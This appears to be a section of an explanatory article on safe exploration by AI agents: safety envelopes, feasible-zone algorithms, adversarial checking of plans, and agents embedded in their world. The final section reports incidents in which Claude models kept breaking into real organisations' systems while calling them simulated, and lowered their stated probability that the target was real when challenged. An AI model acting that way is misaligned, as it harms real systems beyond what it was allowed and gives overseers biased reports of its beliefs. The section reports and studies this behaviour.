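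Deciding whether one policy can succeed with probability 1 in every candidate world can be much harder when there are more worlds. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) reports that the problem takes polynomial time with two worlds but is PSPACE-complete with an arbitrary number.

These results do not apply directly to Cohen and Hutter's agent, which considers only deterministic policies and an unlimited future. They also concern the hardest cases, and many practical problems may be easier. The algorithm that Brice and colleagues tested can take exponential time, but it was much faster than the previous algorithm on standard benchmarks.

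### Kosoy's expanding safety envelope

Checking for safe tests is too hard in general, so Kosoy suggests looking for types of prior that designers can check quickly. Her proposal, the "expanding safety envelope", attaches a set of safe actions to each hypothesis. An action is safe in a state if it preserves the best achievable long-run value. For every state, the set must include at least one action that is best in the long run.

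Suppose a delivery robot has three hypotheses about a footbridge. It can tap the planks, cross empty and come back, cross with a load, or take a detour:

| Hypothesis | Tap | Cross empty | Cross loaded | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Safe, clear ring | Safe, no sag | Safe, best choice | Safe |
| Weak | Safe, clear ring | Safe, planks sag | Bridge collapses | Safe, best choice |
| Rotten | Safe, dull thud | Bridge collapses | Bridge collapses | Safe, best choice |

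The robot proceeds in rounds:

1. It finds the actions that are safe under all three hypotheses, which are tapping and the detour. It chooses among these at random until it has learned what they do.
2. If it hears a dull thud, the bridge is rotten and the robot keeps to the detour. If it hears a clear ring, it rules out "rotten". Crossing empty is safe under both remaining hypotheses, so the robot adds it to its list.
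3. It crosses empty. If the planks sag, the bridge is weak and the detour is best. If they don't, the bridge is sound, and the robot can now carry its load across.

The robot finds the best policy in all three worlds and never takes an action that might be fatal in a world it hasn't ruled out. If the tapping gave the same sound in every world, the procedure would stop in the first round, and the robot would keep taking the detour and never find out about the bridge. In Heaven or Hell, neither button is safe under both hypotheses, so the robot has no permitted action. Kosoy says the agent then "explodes", meaning that the prior has failed the check.

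Designers can run this check in advance without searching through every possible history. Under each hypothesis, an agent that chooses at random among permitted actions eventually settles into a set of states it never leaves. These sets don't overlap, so a world with 100 states has at most 100 of them. The check works out what the agent could learn in each set, adds any actions that have become safe to the permitted ones, and repeats.

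This is an outline of a research programme, and some central questions are open. Kosoy asks what regret bounds such an agent would satisfy. She also asks whether designers whose prior fails the check could find the most probable group of hypotheses that passes it. An agent that used only this group could still fall into a trap if the true hypothesis were not in the group.

Kosoy sums up the approach as optimism about uncertainty that can be resolved with little loss and pessimism about uncertainty that can be resolved only with a large loss. The resulting policy is not exactly Bayes-optimal, because a Bayes-optimal agent would sometimes gamble on an action that might be fatal. In a high-stakes environment, avoiding those gambles may be an advantage.

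### A zone that grows as the model improves

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, built a working algorithm that also expands outwards from what the agent knows to be safe. Instead of a few complete hypotheses, it starts with a list of possible next states for every combination of state and action. It then repeats three steps:

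1. It finds the largest zone of states and actions in which the machine can stay safe forever, even if every action leads to the worst next state on its list.
2. It explores this zone and replaces each list inside it with the next state that actually occurred.
3. It uses these observations to shorten the lists outside the zone, on the assumption that similar actions in similar states have similar results.

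Shorter lists allow a larger zone, which in turn provides more data. The algorithm stops when neither the zone nor the lists change.

Shortening the lists as far as possible is computationally hard. A next state should stay on its list only if one entry can be chosen from every other list so that all the choices are consistent with one another. Yang and colleagues show that this amounts to the NP-hard clique problem, which asks whether a network contains a group of a given size whose members are all directly linked to each other.

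Their algorithm uses a simpler test, which removes a next state if some other list has no entry consistent with it. The test takes polynomial time, but doubling the number of state-action pairs can multiply the work by eight. It may keep entries that the exact method would remove, which makes the safe zone smaller. It never removes the true next state if the original lists included it and the similarity assumption is correct.

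In simulations, the algorithm expanded the zone without breaking any safety constraints. It found all of the true safe zone for a simple moving object, 96% for a steered vehicle and 52% for a pendulum. But the results depended heavily on prior knowledge. For the moving object, the true limit on how fast results could change was 1.73. When Yang and colleagues assumed a limit of 2 instead, the algorithm found only about 1% of the safe zone. When it started without a small region where the model was exactly right, it found 0.04%.

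The algorithm also needs a deterministic world and a machine that engineers can start in any state. Starting the machine in a chosen state is a kind of reset, which the agents in Cohen and Hutter's setting don't have.

Yang and colleagues proved that the zone cannot grow unless data from inside it reduce uncertainty about what lies outside. Their algorithm uses similarity to connect the two. In Kosoy's proposal, the hypotheses provide the connection by linking the sound of a plank to its strength. More computation helps an agent use such a connection, but someone still has to supply it.

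### Searching for a world where the plan fails

Cohen has suggested a different way to approximate the pessimistic agent. The agent would submit its plan to an adversary instead of examining every plausible world-model. The adversary would search for a simple world-model that fits past observations well but in which the plan turns out badly. If it found one, the agent would lower the value it assigns to the plan and look for a better one.

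The delivery robot with β = 0.96 had three worlds in its set: a steel bridge, a sound timber bridge and a rotten one. If it proposes to cross, a good adversary replies with the rotten bridge, and the plan's value falls from 0.9 to 0. The robot can check this by confirming that the model fits the record and that the plan fails in that model.

If the adversary finds nothing, however, the robot can't conclude that the plan is safe. An adversary that considered only the steel and sound timber bridges would leave the plan's value at 0.9. The minimum over some of the worlds is never lower than the minimum over all of them, so an incomplete search can only err by overrating a plan. Moldovan and Abbeel's approximation errs in the opposite direction, towards too much caution.

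The planner makes the adversary's mistakes more harmful because it searches for plans with high scores. Suppose 1,000 attractive plans each contain a fatal flaw, and the adversary has a 99% chance of finding each one. About ten plans will keep their high scores, and the planner may well choose one of them. Giving the planner more computing power without improving the adversary could therefore make the agent more dangerous.

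The theorem about unprecedented events no longer applies to such an agent, because the proof requires the agent to consider the zero-reward copy of the true world, which an adversary might not find. To restore the guarantee, someone would have to prove that the adversary always finds a sufficiently bad world when the set contains one. Cohen acknowledges that practical approximations may ruin the safety results. He expects the most powerful approximations to use current AI methods in place of exact Bayesian reasoning.

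### An agent inside its world

Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can change how the player thinks. Similarly, nothing in AIXI's environment can overwrite its policy.

This assumption can lead a robot to make bad plans. Suppose a robot could install new control software that uses less power. If it plans as AIXI does, it works out the best actions to take after the installation and gives the plan a value of 0.9. But the new software will choose the robot's actions from then on, and it may drive the robot into a river. A robot can make the same mistake about its hardware if it drives through deep water and assumes that its computer will still choose well afterwards.

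An obvious remedy is to have the agent predict its own actions as well as its observations and rewards. Wyeth and Hutter studied a version of AIXI that does this, called joint AIXI. In a simple environment where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on this rule for some infinite sequences of actions.

The failure is possible because AIXI's calculations are harder than those of any world-model in its class. When the agent becomes part of what it has to predict, the truth is no longer in the model class, so realisability fails. The result does not show that joint AIXI would behave badly in practice, because Wyeth and Hutter chose the sequence of actions to cause the failure, and the agent might never take those actions. They also found that rescaling the predicted probabilities to add up to 1 solves the problem in deterministic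 environments.

Reflective AIXI is a version of AIXI whose model class is rich enough to include agents like itself. This makes realisability possible even when the environment contains such agents. However, it still needs unlimited computation, and it is unclear how it would treat improvements to its own program. None of the idealised results provides a rule that stops a robot from damaging its computer.

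Kosoy's simpler reply is to treat any event that breaks the boundary between agent and environment as the destruction of the agent. Destruction is irreversible, so it is a trap. In each hypothesis, designers can replace the states that follow such an event with a permanent state of zero reward. Her delegative agent then avoids the event as it avoids any other trap.

This is a good answer for a robot that might drive into a river, since the agent doesn't have to understand how water destroys its computer. But it requires hypotheses that include the danger and a mentor who avoids it. In a discussion with Kosoy, Shah doubted that designers would have the right hypotheses. He also imagined an AI system building a complicated gadget that the mentor didn't recognise as dangerous. Kosoy replied that a mentor wouldn't build something they didn't understand, so the agent wouldn't either.

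Gradual damage is harder to treat as a trap. A failing memory chip may make a robot's decisions slightly worse each week without destroying the agent at any single moment. Kosoy accepts that a model with only intact and corrupted states is extremely simplified. A strict version of her rule would also forbid useful repairs and upgrades unless the designers specified which changes were harmless.

### When the less likely world is the real one

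Current AI systems also have to choose between a likely hypothesis and a less likely one under which their actions would do serious harm. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online.

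Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated while taking actions that harmed real systems. When researchers later replayed part of the record and asked the model for the probability that its target was real, it answered 5%. They reminded it that it had said it would not take this step against a real target, and asked why it was continuing. It lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less and defended continuing.

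The example illustrates the theory but does not test it, because Claude is not a pessimistic agent and does not calculate expected values over an explicit set of world-models. Suppose an agent did, and that continuing is worth 1 if the target is simulated and 0 if it is real, while stopping is worth 0.5 either way. If there is a 5% chance that the target is real, continuing is worth 0.95 on average, so a Bayes-optimal agent continues. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.96 has both worlds in its set, so continuing has a pessimistic value of 0 and the agent either stops or asks its mentor.

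If the agent lowers the probability of a real target to 2%, the simulated world has a probability of 98% and is the only world in the set, so the pessimistic agent also continues. The worst-case rule therefore protects people only if the agent's probabilities reflect its evidence.

Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased, so its 5% estimate was not a sound posterior probability. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence after about 1% of its actions.

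More accurate probabilities might not have stopped the model. In one replay, stronger evidence that the systems were real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it took the unauthorised actions about as often as before. It mostly stood down only when the researchers stated unambiguously that the target was on the public internet. A pessimistic agent's decisions follow from its beliefs by definition, but developers of current systems have to test whether a model's decisions follow from its beliefs.
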